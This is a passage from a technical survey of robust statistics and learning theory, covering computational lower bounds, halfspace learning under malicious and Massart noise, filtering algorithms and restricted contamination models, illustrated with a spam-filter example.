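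Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that SQ algorithms cannot do much better. With noticeably fewer than k² messages, they need a number of queries that grows like D raised to a power of k. This gap also exists under Huber contamination, because the adversary only adds messages. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* also lists the gap as established.

The table compares this gap with others that follow from a hidden direction. It gives sample sizes up to constant and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds for efficient methods have exponents slightly below those shown.

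| Task | Unlimited time | Efficient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal data with unknown variances of at most 1, to an error below a small multiple of √η | D | D² |
| Variance in every direction, to within a constant factor | D | D² |
| Mean with k non-zero coordinates, to constant error | k | k² |
| Mixture of two well-separated normal distributions with the same unknown covariance, without contamination | D | D² |

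The same approach gives lower bounds for learning linear classifiers from adversarial labels, for list-decodable mean estimation, and for regression with contaminated responses. For regression, *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that efficient methods need a sample size that grows with the inverse square of the clean fraction, instead of its inverse.

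### Private estimators

Gaps in robust estimation also limit algorithms that protect privacy. A differentially private algorithm randomises its output so that changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵃ, where a smaller a means stronger privacy. Changing 50 records then changes the probability by at most a factor of e^(50a), or about 148 if a = 0.1. If the algorithm is inaccurate with probability 0.001 on 1,000 clean records, it is inaccurate with probability at most 0.15 after an adversary rewrites 50 of them.

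Georgiev and Hopkins used this connection in 2022 to show that a private algorithm with a small enough failure probability is also robust. Evidence that no efficient robust algorithm can reach a certain accuracy is therefore also evidence that no efficient private algorithm with such a small failure probability can.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, found a gap of this kind when the unknown mean comes from a known normal distribution. Without privacy, the best estimate is the sample mean, shrunk towards the centre of that distribution. When the known distribution is about as wide as the sampling error in each coordinate, privacy shifts this estimate by about D/(an) if computing time is unlimited. Their polynomial-time algorithm, built from a robust estimator of the sample mean, adds about D^(3/4)/(a^(1/2)n^(3/4)) to this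 shift. With D = 10,000, n = 4 million and a = 1, these amounts are about 0.0025 and 0.011, ignoring constants and logarithms, and both are well below the ordinary sampling error of about 0.05. The evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the extra shift rests on the low-degree heuristic and applies to algorithms whose failure probability is exponentially small in D.

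## Which classifiers can be learned efficiently from corrupted examples?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reaches the best possible error for filters with fixed labels, but it is hard to carry out even for linear classifiers. A linear classifier, or halfspace, multiplies each of a message's D measurements by a weight and calls the message spam if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the sample is clean, linear programming can find, in polynomial time, weights that fit every label. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the company has to look for the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Checking the hyperplanes that pass through D of the messages would be enough, but for D = 20 there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ of them. Klivans and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case.

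Returning some other kind of classifier is unlikely to avoid this difficulty, because there is strong evidence that no efficient learner can handle adversarial labels well, even for linear classifiers, if honest mail may follow any distribution. Kearns and Li's work implies a modest guarantee for this case. The company repeatedly picks a small random part of its sample, hoping to miss every corrupted message, and fits a classifier to that part by linear programming. For an error of 0.1 with D = 20, each part needs about 200 messages, ignoring constants. If η = 0.005, a random set of 200 is entirely honest with probability 0.37, so a few attempts are enough. If η = 0.05, the probability is about 0.00004. In general, the error this method can guarantee is of order ηD, which is useless for D = 10,000 unless η is tiny.

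Efficient algorithms with better guarantees therefore assume something about the honest inputs. Some assume only that the distribution of these inputs belongs to a well-behaved family. Others need a sample of unlabelled mail from a trusted server, which they compare with the corrupted sample.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose the 10,000 measurements are standard normal, and a message x is spam when w\*·x > 0, for an unknown vector w\* of length 1. Two classifiers of this form disagree on a share of mail equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. A simple way to estimate w\* is to average the messages after flipping the sign of the legitimate ones. On clean data, this average points along w\* and has length √(2/π), or about 0.8. But an adversary with η = 0.05 can shift it by 5, just as it can shift the sample mean. To do this, the adversary plants messages of ordinary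 length that all point in one direction. If that direction is perpendicular to w\*, the average turns by about 81 degrees, and the resulting classifier mislabels 45 per cent of mail.

*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) gives an algorithm that removes outliers from the sample before averaging it. Like the later filters for means, it removes them along the direction of greatest variance, and it stops when the variance in every direction is at most of order log D. This limits how far corrupted examples can shift the average, so the error is of order √(η log(D/η)) when the inputs are uniform on a ball.

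They also covered isotropic log-concave distributions, which have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, and a density whose logarithm is concave. This family includes the normal distribution and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution on any convex body. Here the average may point in a different direction from w\* even on clean data, but the classifier it gives is still better than random guessing. A boosting algorithm combines many such weak classifiers into an accurate one by repeatedly giving more weight to the messages that earlier classifiers got wrong. The extra weight may fall on planted messages, so the guarantee is worse, of order (η log²(D/η))^(1/3).

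Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, removed the dependence on D. Their algorithm starts with a rough classifier w and improves it in rounds:

1. Keep only the messages in a band around the current boundary, where |w·x| ≤ b.
2. Give each of these messages a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to limit the influence of outliers.
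3. Among the vectors u close to w, find the one with the smallest weighted average of max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/τ), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and τ is proportional to b. This becomes the new w.
4. Shrink b by a constant factor and return to step 1.

The quantity in step 3 is the hinge loss, which is zero for messages well onto the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side. Unlike the number of mistakes, it is convex, so a computer can minimise it quickly.

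Awasthi and colleagues call this restriction to a band "localisation". Classifiers close to w differ almost only near the boundary, so one that mislabels a tenth of the messages in the band adds errors on only about 0.1b of all mail. But the adversary can put all its messages in the band, which raises the contamination rate there. With η = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the band contains about 8 per cent of honest, normally distributed mail, and planted messages make up about 11 per cent of what the company keeps. With b = 0.01, they would make up 56 per cent. The algorithm can therefore shrink the band only until b is a constant multiple of η, and its final error is of order η.

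Step 2 needs the weights because a planted message in the band can still be very long and lie far on the wrong side of vectors slightly different from w. A few such messages could dominate the average hinge loss. The honest messages in the band have variance about 1 in most directions but only of order b² along w and the vectors close to it. The algorithm uses linear programming to find weights that keep the variance along all those vectors at order b². This limit becomes stricter as the band narrows, whereas the 2009 limit stays at order log D.

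The table gives the guarantees under malicious noise, ignoring constants in every row and logarithms in the first and third. Kalai and co-authors proved the second and third guarantees in 2005.

| Method | Honest inputs | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting random parts of the sample | any distribution | ηD |
| Averaging | uniform on a ball | η√D |
| Averaging after removing messages too close together | uniform on a ball | ηD^(1/4) |
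| Removing outliers, then averaging | uniform on a ball | √(η log(D/η)) |
| Removing outliers, then boosting | isotropic log-concave | (η log²(D/η))^(1/3) |
| Localisation | isotropic log-concave | η |

Localisation also means that the company needs fewer labels, because it uses only those for messages in the band. The original analysis required a sample that grows as D³, but *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) showed that the same algorithm needs only about D/ε messages for a total error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also extended this result to strong contamination, provided that the company can draw a fresh batch in each round and the adversary corrupts a fraction η of each batch.

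### Yes-or-no features

Localisation fails if each measurement is a yes-or-no feature, coded as +1 or −1. Suppose all combinations of features are equally common (the uniform distribution on the hypercube). If w gives equal weight to two features and ignores the rest, w·x is zero for half of all messages, so every band around the boundary, however narrow, contains at least half of them.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for this case whose running time is polynomial in both D and 1/ε. The algorithm first finds the few features with the most influence on the labels, then tries two approaches. The first works if the true rule depends almost entirely on these features. Linear programming can then learn the rule from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted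 examples. The second approach covers the other case, where the remaining features have weights of similar size and their weighted sum behaves almost like a normal variable. The algorithm learns the large weights from a small sample, treating the rest as random noise, and finds the small weights by minimising a convex loss.

The algorithm's error guarantee is weak, of order η^(1/25) + ε. At η = 0.05 the first term is 0.89, which is worse than guessing. Reducing it to 0.1 would require η = 10⁻²⁵, even if the hidden constant were 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that the constant 25 can probably be improved. The result matters mainly because it shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

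### Data with a margin

In some data, no honest message lies close to the boundary. When messages are scaled to length at most 1, the margin γ is the smallest distance from an honest message to the boundary. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved that if the margin is the only assumption about the honest data, no method that minimises a convex substitute for the number of mistakes can guarantee an error below order η/γ. For γ = 0.01, that is about 100η. They also gave a simple algorithm that does not minimise a convex substitute and whose error guarantee is lower by a factor of order √log(1/γ), or about 2 for γ = 0.01.

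Under stronger assumptions about the honest data, an efficient algorithm can reach any desired error ε at a fixed contamination rate. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) gives such an algorithm, which reweights the hinge loss. It assumes that the honest data come from a mixture of log-concave distributions, and that every honest message has a constant share of the honest mail close to it in the direction that separates the two classes. The lower bounds from the two-worlds argument do not apply here, because they need a small, isolated group of honest messages for the adversary to imitate. But the tolerated rate is 2⁻³², or about one message in four billion. The margin must also grow with log(1/ε), so the company can reach a smaller error only if its data are better separated.

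In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, Li (2026) traced both limitations to the method's use of variances alone to detect outliers. In an example of Li's construction, η = 0.01 and 2 per cent of the data are honest messages in two clusters, at +10 and −10 along some direction. The adversary plants its 1 per cent in the same clusters with labels of its choice. The planted messages add 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, which is within the normal range, and no weighting that ignores the labels can separate them from the honest messages there. But together they pull on the classifier with a force of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is √η.

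A test of fourth moments would detect such clusters. Li's algorithm checks moments up to degree 2t, which reduces the pull to order η^(1−1/(2t)). Its running time grows like the sample size raised to a power proportional to t. Higher degrees raise the tolerated rate only up to a constant well below ½. Li also showed that a method of this type needs either the factor log(1/ε) in the margin or higher moments. These barriers apply only to methods that use low-degree moments to learn about the honest data, so a different kind of efficient algorithm might avoid them.

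### Polynomial regression

Localisation relies on the geometry of a single flat boundary. A more general approach approximates the true rule c with a polynomial. Suppose some polynomial p\* of degree ℓ in the D measurements has an average error |p\*(x) − c(x)| of at most ε over honest mail. The company finds the polynomial p of degree ℓ with the smallest average |p(x) − y| on its sample by solving a linear program with about D^ℓ unknown coefficients. It then calls a message spam if p(x) exceeds a threshold between −1 and 1, choosing the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

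This works if the adversary can change only labels. Flipping a label changes |p\*(x) − y| by at most 2, so the average of |p\*(x) − y| over a large sample is at most 2η + ε, and the polynomial p that the company finds has an average no higher than that. A random threshold disagrees with a message's received label y with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the best threshold disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε/2 of the received labels. Since at most a fraction η of those labels disagree with c, the error against c is at most 2η + ε/2.

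If the adversary can also change inputs, a single message can make the method fail. Suppose c depends on the sign of z = w\*·x and p\* is 1.5z − 0.5z³, a crude approximation of the sign for moderate z. In 10,000 dimensions, the adversary can plant a message of ordinary length that points exactly along w\*, so that z = 100 and p\* is about −500,000. In a sample of 1,000, this message raises the average |p\*(x) − y| by about 500, so the regression will return some other polynomial that happens to fit the planted message.

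Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solved this problem by generalising the filter for means, which compares only variances. Their filter looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average absolute value is tiny on honest mail but not on the received sample. It then removes the messages on which this polynomial exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that almost all the removed messages are planted, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

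The filter does not need p\* as an input. Because c(x) is always +1 or −1 and p\* approximates it well on honest mail, the polynomial p\*² − 1 has a small average there. Once the filter stops, p\*² − 1 must also have a small average on the surviving sample. Messages on which p\* is very large would raise that average, so only a few of them can survive. The remaining planted messages therefore add only order η + ε to the average |p\*(x) − y|, and polynomial regression works again. A more careful version of the argument gives an error of 2η + ε, the best possible for fixed labels.

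A class of classifiers can be learned efficiently from corrupted examples if low-degree polynomials approximate it in average squared error and the uncorrupted examples come from a hypercontractive distribution. Hypercontractive roughly means that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Normal, log-concave and many discrete distributions qualify. The result was unexpected because theorists had believed that such approximations helped only against corrupted labels. Earlier algorithms for strong contamination needed sandwiching polynomials, which are two polynomials that are close to each other on average, one never above the classifier and the other never below it. For some classes, such as monotone classifiers, sandwiching polynomials need a far higher degree than ordinary approximations.

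### Reaching η + ε

Randomised filters can achieve error below 2η, but Blanc's search for one with error η + ε is too slow to use. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method that uses an ERM oracle, and showed that the oracle isn't needed for classes with good polynomial approximations.

For every rule, the filter's error must be at most ε above the rule's corruption certificate, which is the most corruption that any check can certify if the rule is true. Finding such a filter directly seems hard, but a filter and a check are easy to compute from a given mixture of rules. The filter is the mixture's weighted majority vote, and the check is its average vote. Blanc had shown that, for this pair, the filter's error minus the certified corruption is at most ε on average over the rules in the mixture.

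Klivans and colleagues turn this into a repeated game:

1. Start with any rule from the class as the mixture.
2. Compute the majority filter and the check that answer the current mixture.
3. Give every rule a score, which is the filter's error against that rule minus the corruption that the check certifies for it.
4. Use one call to the ERM oracle to find a rule with a high total score so far, and mix it into the current mixture.
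5. After T rounds, return a filter that picks one of the T majority filters at random for each message.

Each score is a weighted sum of the rule's labels on the corrupted and trusted samples, so the algorithm can find a high-scoring rule by solving a weighted ERM problem, without listing all the scores. A rule with a high score gains weight in the mixture, which pulls the next majority filters towards it and lowers its score.

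The proof uses a theorem about online optimisation, in which an algorithm makes a series of choices and learns how good each one was only after making it. By this theorem, no fixed rule's average score can exceed that of the mixtures by more than order T^(−1/4). The mixtures never score above ε, by Blanc's result, so the true rule's average score is at most ε plus order T^(−1/4), even though the algorithm never learns which rule is the true one. This means that the average error of the T filters against the true rule exceeds the average corruption certified for that rule by at most ε plus order T^(−1/4). No check can certify much more than η for the true rule, so the error is at most η plus order ε once T is of order 1/ε⁴.

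The published version uses T = (300/ε)⁴, which is about 10¹⁵ oracle calls for ε = 0.05. Far fewer rounds might be enough in practice.

Without an oracle, the algorithm replaces the mixture with a polynomial of degree ℓ and updates its coefficients by gradient steps. In the proof, a polynomial that approximates the true rule takes the place of the rule itself. The proof would again fail if that polynomial took very large values on planted messages, and filtering the sample once at the start leaves too much error to reach η. Klivans and colleagues instead filter in every round, with weights that depend on the current check. The filters can run many times because, apart from a small initial loss, they remove at least as many planted messages as honest ones. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed the proof of this step, and Klivans and colleagues checked it. No efficient algorithm had previously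 reached an error of η + ε, even for one linear classifier with normally distributed inputs.

The new algorithm also narrows the gap between what can be learned efficiently from corrupted labels and from corrupted examples. For normal inputs and for uniform yes-or-no features, earlier work had shown that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm can efficiently learn a natural class from adversarial labels only if low-degree polynomials approximate its rules in average absolute error. This condition is weaker than closeness in average squared error, but Klivans and colleagues proved that it is enough for learning from corrupted examples. If a polynomial q is close to a rule c in absolute error, the sign of q agrees with c on almost all inputs, so the learner can try to learn the sign of q and treat the few disagreements as additional contamination. A different polynomial, of higher degree, approximates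 the sign of q in squared error.

For these two input distributions, any natural class that SQ algorithms can learn efficiently from adversarial labels can therefore also be learned efficiently under strong contamination. For yes-or-no features, the last step depends on a theorem that Klivans and colleagues have not verified, from OpenAI's bulk release of mathematical papers in 2026. The conversion also requires a lot of computation, because it raises the degree from ℓ to order ℓ²/ε⁴, which is about a million when ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1.

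For many specific classes, a more direct argument avoids most of this overhead and nearly matches the best known running times for corrupted labels. The table gives some running times for error η + ε, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class | Honest inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One linear classifier | normal, or uniform yes-or-no features | D^(1/ε²) |
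| Messages that satisfy k linear conditions at once | normal, or uniform yes-or-no features | D^(log k/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform yes-or-no features | D^(log(s/ε)) |

These times are polynomial in D for a fixed ε, but only the last is remotely practical. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, learning a linear classifier would take about 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ steps. Exhaustive search through the hyperplanes that pass through 100 of 10,000 messages would take about 10²⁴² steps, so the polynomial method has a real advantage only when D is much larger than 1/ε². Learning a decision tree of size 16 would take about 10¹⁵ steps.

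There is evidence that the exponent 1/ε² is necessary when the adversary corrupts labels and the learner must get within ε of the best linear classifier's error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a noticeably smaller exponent for yes-or-no features would also speed up learning parity functions from noisy labels, which theorists believe is hard. These lower bounds do not automatically apply to strong contamination, where the learner tries to match the true rule rather than the labels it receives.

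If an error of a constant multiple of η is acceptable, localisation avoids the exponent on log-concave data and runs in time polynomial in both D and 1/ε. For corrupted labels, Amit Daniely combined localisation with polynomial regression in 2015 and reached an error of (1+μ)·OPT + ε on uniformly distributed inputs, where OPT is the error of the best linear classifier. The running time is polynomial for any fixed μ > 0, but its exponent grows as μ shrinks.

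## How does adversarial contamination differ from noisy labels?

If careless annotators mislabel 30 per cent of the company's messages at random, a large enough sample still gives a filter with almost no error. No sample size guarantees this if an adversary chooses which 30 per cent to mislabel.

### Thirty per cent at random, thirty per cent by choice

Suppose one newsletter, x\*, makes up 60 per cent of all mail, so a sample of 10,000 messages contains about 6,000 copies of it. If each label is wrong at random with probability 30 per cent, about 4,200 copies have the right label, and a majority vote finds it. Rarer messages need a larger sample before the vote is reliable. The majority is wrong with probability about 8 per cent for a message that has appeared 11 times, and about 0.001 per cent for one that has appeared 101 times.

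An adversary that controls 30 per cent of the labels can reverse 3,000 of the 6,000 labels on x\*, leaving them evenly split. The same would be true in a sample of ten million. By the two-worlds argument, a filter with fixed labels may be wrong on 60 per cent of all mail, and a filter that labels x\* by tossing a coin may be wrong on 30 per cent.

Most real messages never repeat, so the company has to pool evidence across messages. Under random noise at rate η, a rule with true error e disagrees with a share

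η + (1−2η)e

of the received labels. With η = 0.3, the true rule disagrees with 30 per cent of them and a rule with an error of 5 per cent disagrees with 32 per cent, so the rule with the fewest disagreements is the right one in the long run. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced this model, now called random classification noise, and showed that a sample of polynomial size is enough for any η below ½. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sample size of order d/(εΔ²), up to logarithmic factors, where Δ = ½ − η. For ε = 0.05 and η = 0.3 this is 500d, compared with 20d for clean labels.

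Empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data, is computationally hard in general. Angluin and Laird gave a polynomial-time method for one important class of rules, the k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition holds if at least one of its alternatives, of which there are at most k, is true.

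### Between random and adversarial labels

Let η(x) be the probability that message x arrives with the wrong label. Under random classification noise, η(x) = η for every message. Under agnostic noise, the adversary must only keep the average of η(x) at or below η, so it can concentrate all the wrong labels on x\*. Two other noise models fall between these.

Under Massart noise, the adversary chooses a flip probability η(x) for each message x, up to a cap η < ½. In an equivalent version that Robert Sloan defined in 1988, the adversary gains control of each label independently with probability η. From here on, η denotes the cap when the noise is Massart noise. The corrupted fraction is the average of η(x), which may be much smaller than η. This average equals OPT, the share of received labels that disagree with the true rule c.

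Under Tsybakov noise, η(x) can get arbitrarily close to ½, but only for a small share of messages. For constants A and α between 0 and 1, the share of messages with η(x) ≥ ½ − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t up to ½. With α = ½, for example, the share within 0.01 of ½ is at most 0.01A.

In both of these models the right label is still the more likely one, so a company with enough data and computing time can learn c. On a message x where a filter disagrees with c, the filter's expected error on the received label is 1 − 2η(x) higher than c's. If the filter's overall error on the received labels is within ε of OPT, its error against c is therefore at most ε/(1−2η) under Massart noise and of order ε^α under Tsybakov noise. Both bounds go to zero as the sample grows. Under agnostic noise, the same filter can be wrong on 2η of all mail however large the sample is.

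### Why statistical queries survive random noise

Some learning algorithms fail after a single wrong label. Suppose spam is the mail that meets every condition on an unknown list, such as "contains a link" and "comes from an unknown sender". With clean labels, an algorithm can start with all possible conditions and delete each one that some spam message violates. But if one legitimate message is mislabeled as spam, the algorithm can permanently delete correct conditions. A safer version estimates, for each condition, the share of all mail that is spam and violates it, and deletes the condition only if that share is noticeably above zero.

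The safer version is a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, and random noise changes the answers to its queries in a predictable way. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* derives the correction. Suppose 10 per cent of mail mentions a prize, and 80 per cent of that is spam. With η = 0.3, the share of prize messages that arrive with the label "spam" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. In general, a true share p turns into q = η + (1−2η)p, so the company can recover it as

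p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η),

which here is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The correction applies only to messages for which the label affects the answer to the query. The company can pick these out because the noise does not touch the texts.

Dividing by 1−2η also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 2.5 at η = 0.3 and 50 at η = 0.49. To compensate, the company needs about 6 times as many messages in the first case and 2,500 times as many in the second. If it does not know η, it can run the learner with several guesses for η and keep the resulting filter that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. By the formula for disagreements, that filter also has the smallest true error.

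In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns proved that any class that statistical query (SQ) algorithms can learn efficiently remains efficiently learnable under random label noise at any rate below ½. This covers nearly all classes with a known efficient learner, with the notable exception of parity functions. Some classes that SQ algorithms cannot learn efficiently are still learnable under this noise. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns one such class, parities of a small set of features (of order log D · log log D), from randomly flipped labels.

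The correction fails under Massart noise. Suppose the flip probability is capped at 0.3 and 62 per cent of prize messages are labelled "spam". It could be that 80 per cent of them are spam and the adversary flips each label with probability 0.3, or that 62 per cent are spam and it flips none. Both cases produce the same share of "spam" labels, so no formula can recover the true share from the labels.

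### Learning linear classifiers under Massart noise

Under Massart noise, each label is flipped with some probability no greater than η. For about thirty years, no one knew whether an efficient algorithm could learn linear classifiers under this noise when the examples may follow any distribution. No efficient algorithm was known to guarantee even 49 per cent error when η was 1 per cent. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error on the received labels is at most η + ε, for any ε > 0.

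Their algorithm uses a loss function that charges a classifier w an amount (1−λ)|w·x| for each received label it gets wrong and credits it with λ|w·x| for each one it gets right, where λ is about η. If err(x) is the probability that w disagrees with the label on x, the average loss on x is

(err(x) − λ)·|w·x|.

For the true classifier, err(x) = η(x), which is at most η, so with λ slightly above η its average loss is negative. The loss is convex, so the company can find a w whose average loss is also negative. This w may still be wrong on most mail, because messages far from its boundary count for more in the average. But since the average is negative, there is some distance T such that, among messages at least T from the boundary, w disagrees with less than a fraction λ of the labels. The algorithm uses w to label those messages, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest. The final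 filter is a list of linear classifiers, each applied to the messages that the earlier ones left over.

The repetition is necessary under Massart noise. Minimising one convex loss over all the data is enough for random noise with a margin, but Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no convex loss used this way guarantees an error even slightly below ½ under Massart noise.

The guarantee is weak if the cap is much higher than the average. Suppose the adversary flips labels with probability 0.3 on 1 per cent of the mail and never touches the rest. The true rule disagrees with 0.3 per cent of the labels, but the algorithm may disagree with 30 per cent. Since 2019 theorists have accumulated strong evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general:

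- Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η, even when OPT is almost as small as 1/D.
- Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised this limit to η itself, even if the adversary leaves the overwhelming majority of labels alone.
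- Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the constant-multiple limit from SQ algorithms to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that the cryptographic problem of learning with errors takes nearly exponential time.

If OPT is well below 1/D, the problem is easy, because a sample large enough to learn from will probably contain no wrong labels.

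The adversary in these proofs is weaker than an agnostic one, but it can still choose where to flip labels, and it uses this choice to hide a direction v. In Diakonikolas and Kane's construction, the spam and the legitimate mail each match many moments of a normal distribution along v, so an efficient SQ algorithm cannot do noticeably better than always predicting the more common label. The adversary places its rare flips where the two kinds of mail would otherwise reveal v.

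A single linear boundary across v could not produce such data, because two groups that match in enough moments have almost the same share of points on each side of any such boundary. The construction therefore labels points using the sign of a polynomial, which switches several times along v. This rule becomes a linear classifier when products of the original measurements are added as new measurements. Uniform noise could not hide the rule, because the company could undo the noise with the 1−2η correction.

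Tsybakov noise is worse for efficient methods. Its cap η is effectively ½, so guaranteeing an error of η is no better than random guessing. Nasser and Tiegel showed that guaranteeing any error below ½ is hard for SQ algorithms when α is bounded away from 1. The table compares the four models for linear classifiers when honest mail may follow any distribution.

| Noise | Chance of a wrong label on x | Error against c, unlimited data and time | Error on received labels, efficient methods |
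|---|---|---|---|
| Random | exactly η | 0 | η + ε, which is optimal |
| Massart | at most η, adversary's choice | 0 | η + ε, far from OPT if most labels are clean |
| Tsybakov | below ½, rarely close to it | 0 | evidence that nothing beats ½ |
| Agnostic | anything, average at most η | 2η, or η with coin tosses | evidence that nothing beats ½ |

Assumptions about the input distribution make the problem much easier. Polynomial-time algorithms reach OPT + ε for boundaries through the origin when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, and later work extended this to broader families, such as those in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020). A company can't simply assume that its data meet these conditions. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) belongs to a line of work on algorithms that also test the sample, and whose guarantee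 must hold whenever the test accepts it.

### Restricted adversaries in estimation

In estimation too, the error can go to zero if the adversary is limited at every point instead of by one overall budget. Under Huber contamination with η = 0.1, no estimate of a normal mean can reliably come within less than 0.14 of the true value. Four newer models restrict the adversary in different ways.

In realizable contamination, the adversary can only remove values, not insert them. For each possible value, it chooses a probability of at most η that a sample with that value goes missing. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) describes this as a counterpart of Massart noise for unlabelled data. An adversary with an overall budget of 10% could delete the largest tenth of the values, but this one must leave each sample in place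 with probability at least 1−η, whatever its value.

Suppose η = 0.2 and the true mean is either 0 or 0.1. Deletions can hide a difference between the two bell curves only where one is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as high as the other. Above about 2.3, the second curve is more than 1.25 times as high as the first, so the values in the tail, about 1 per cent of the data, eventually settle the question. This works even if η exceeds ½. For an error of r in D dimensions, the necessary sample size is of order

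D/(r²(1−η)) + exp(k), where k is of order (ln(1/(1−η))/r)².

Efficient methods apparently need about D^k messages. If η = 0.2, r = 0.1, D = 10,000 and all hidden constants are 1, then k is about 5, and the two sample sizes are about 1.25 million and 10²⁰. The lower bound again comes from hiding a direction, this time by deletion. In *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for covariances but not for linear regression. For regression, minimising one convex function is nearly optimal, even if the chance that a message goes missing depends on both its measurements and its response.

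In mean-shift contamination, each planted value is a draw from the honest distribution plus a shift that the adversary chooses. The two-worlds argument for Huber contamination requires planted values that fill the gap between two bell curves. Their density is zero on one side of the midpoint and rises abruptly on the other, and no mixture of shifted bell curves has this shape.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) uses Fourier analysis to estimate a mean θ when each data point is the sum of a shift and noise from a known distribution, and at least a fraction 1−η of the shifts equal θ. The Fourier transform of the data's distribution is the product of the transforms for the noise and the shifts, so the estimator can divide out the noise and test candidate values of θ against what remains. To rule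 out a candidate at distance r from θ, it must use a frequency of at least about η/r. The transform of normal noise is tiny at high frequencies, so the sample size grows like exp((η/r)²), up to a constant in the exponent, and halving the error raises it to roughly its fourth power. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data for Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak, and only about twice as much for noise that is uniform on an interval.

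If the density's Fourier transform is zero beyond some frequency, as it is for a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², the error cannot go to zero. A polynomial-time estimator from 2025 is nearly optimal for normal data, so this model has no large information-computation gap in that case.

**Corrupted responses that depend on the inputs.** The other two models concern regression, where the company predicts the time y that a user spends reading a message as β·x plus noise of standard deviation σ. In Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, the measurements x are clean, but the adversary replaces each response with probability η by a value that may depend on x. If there is only one measurement, the adversary can shift the typical response at any x by about ησ, whereas an error of r in β shifts it by r|x|. Large values of |x|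 therefore expose small errors in β. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the estimator discards the messages with |x| below about 1.5, which leaves about 1,300, and applies median regression to those. In D dimensions, the best possible error is of order

σ(√(D/n) + η/√log(nη²/D + e)), where e ≈ 2.718,

which goes to zero, though slowly. The result contradicts a lower bound in an earlier paper, whose proof Diakonikolas and colleagues report to be incorrect.

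Efficient methods probably cannot achieve error noticeably below order ησ. The optimal estimator searches through all directions of x, and any statistical query (SQ) algorithm that achieves such error needs exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. The smaller error also depends on the per-message limit on corruption. If the adversary may choose which responses to corrupt, it can concentrate on the messages with large |x|, and the error stays at order ησ even with unlimited computing time.

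With **oblivious responses**, the errors are independent of x, and a fraction α of responses have no error. Even if α is 0.01, the company can recover β exactly, because the residual y − w·x is zero for 1 per cent of messages when w = β, and almost never when w is wrong. This takes a sample of order D/α, whereas the known efficient methods need D/α². With D = 100, that is about 10,000 messages compared with a million.

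Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √D/α², up to logarithms, for efficient SQ algorithms, which establishes the dependence on α but not on D. In their hard case, the errors lie on a fine, evenly spaced grid and look like normal noise in any coarse average. This evidence is weaker than that for the other gaps, because the clean responses are free of noise and lattice methods have beaten SQ bounds on other noise-free problems.

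| Restriction on the adversary | Can the error go to zero? | Information-computation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each value goes missing with probability at most η | yes, even for η > ½ | large for means and covariances, not for regression |
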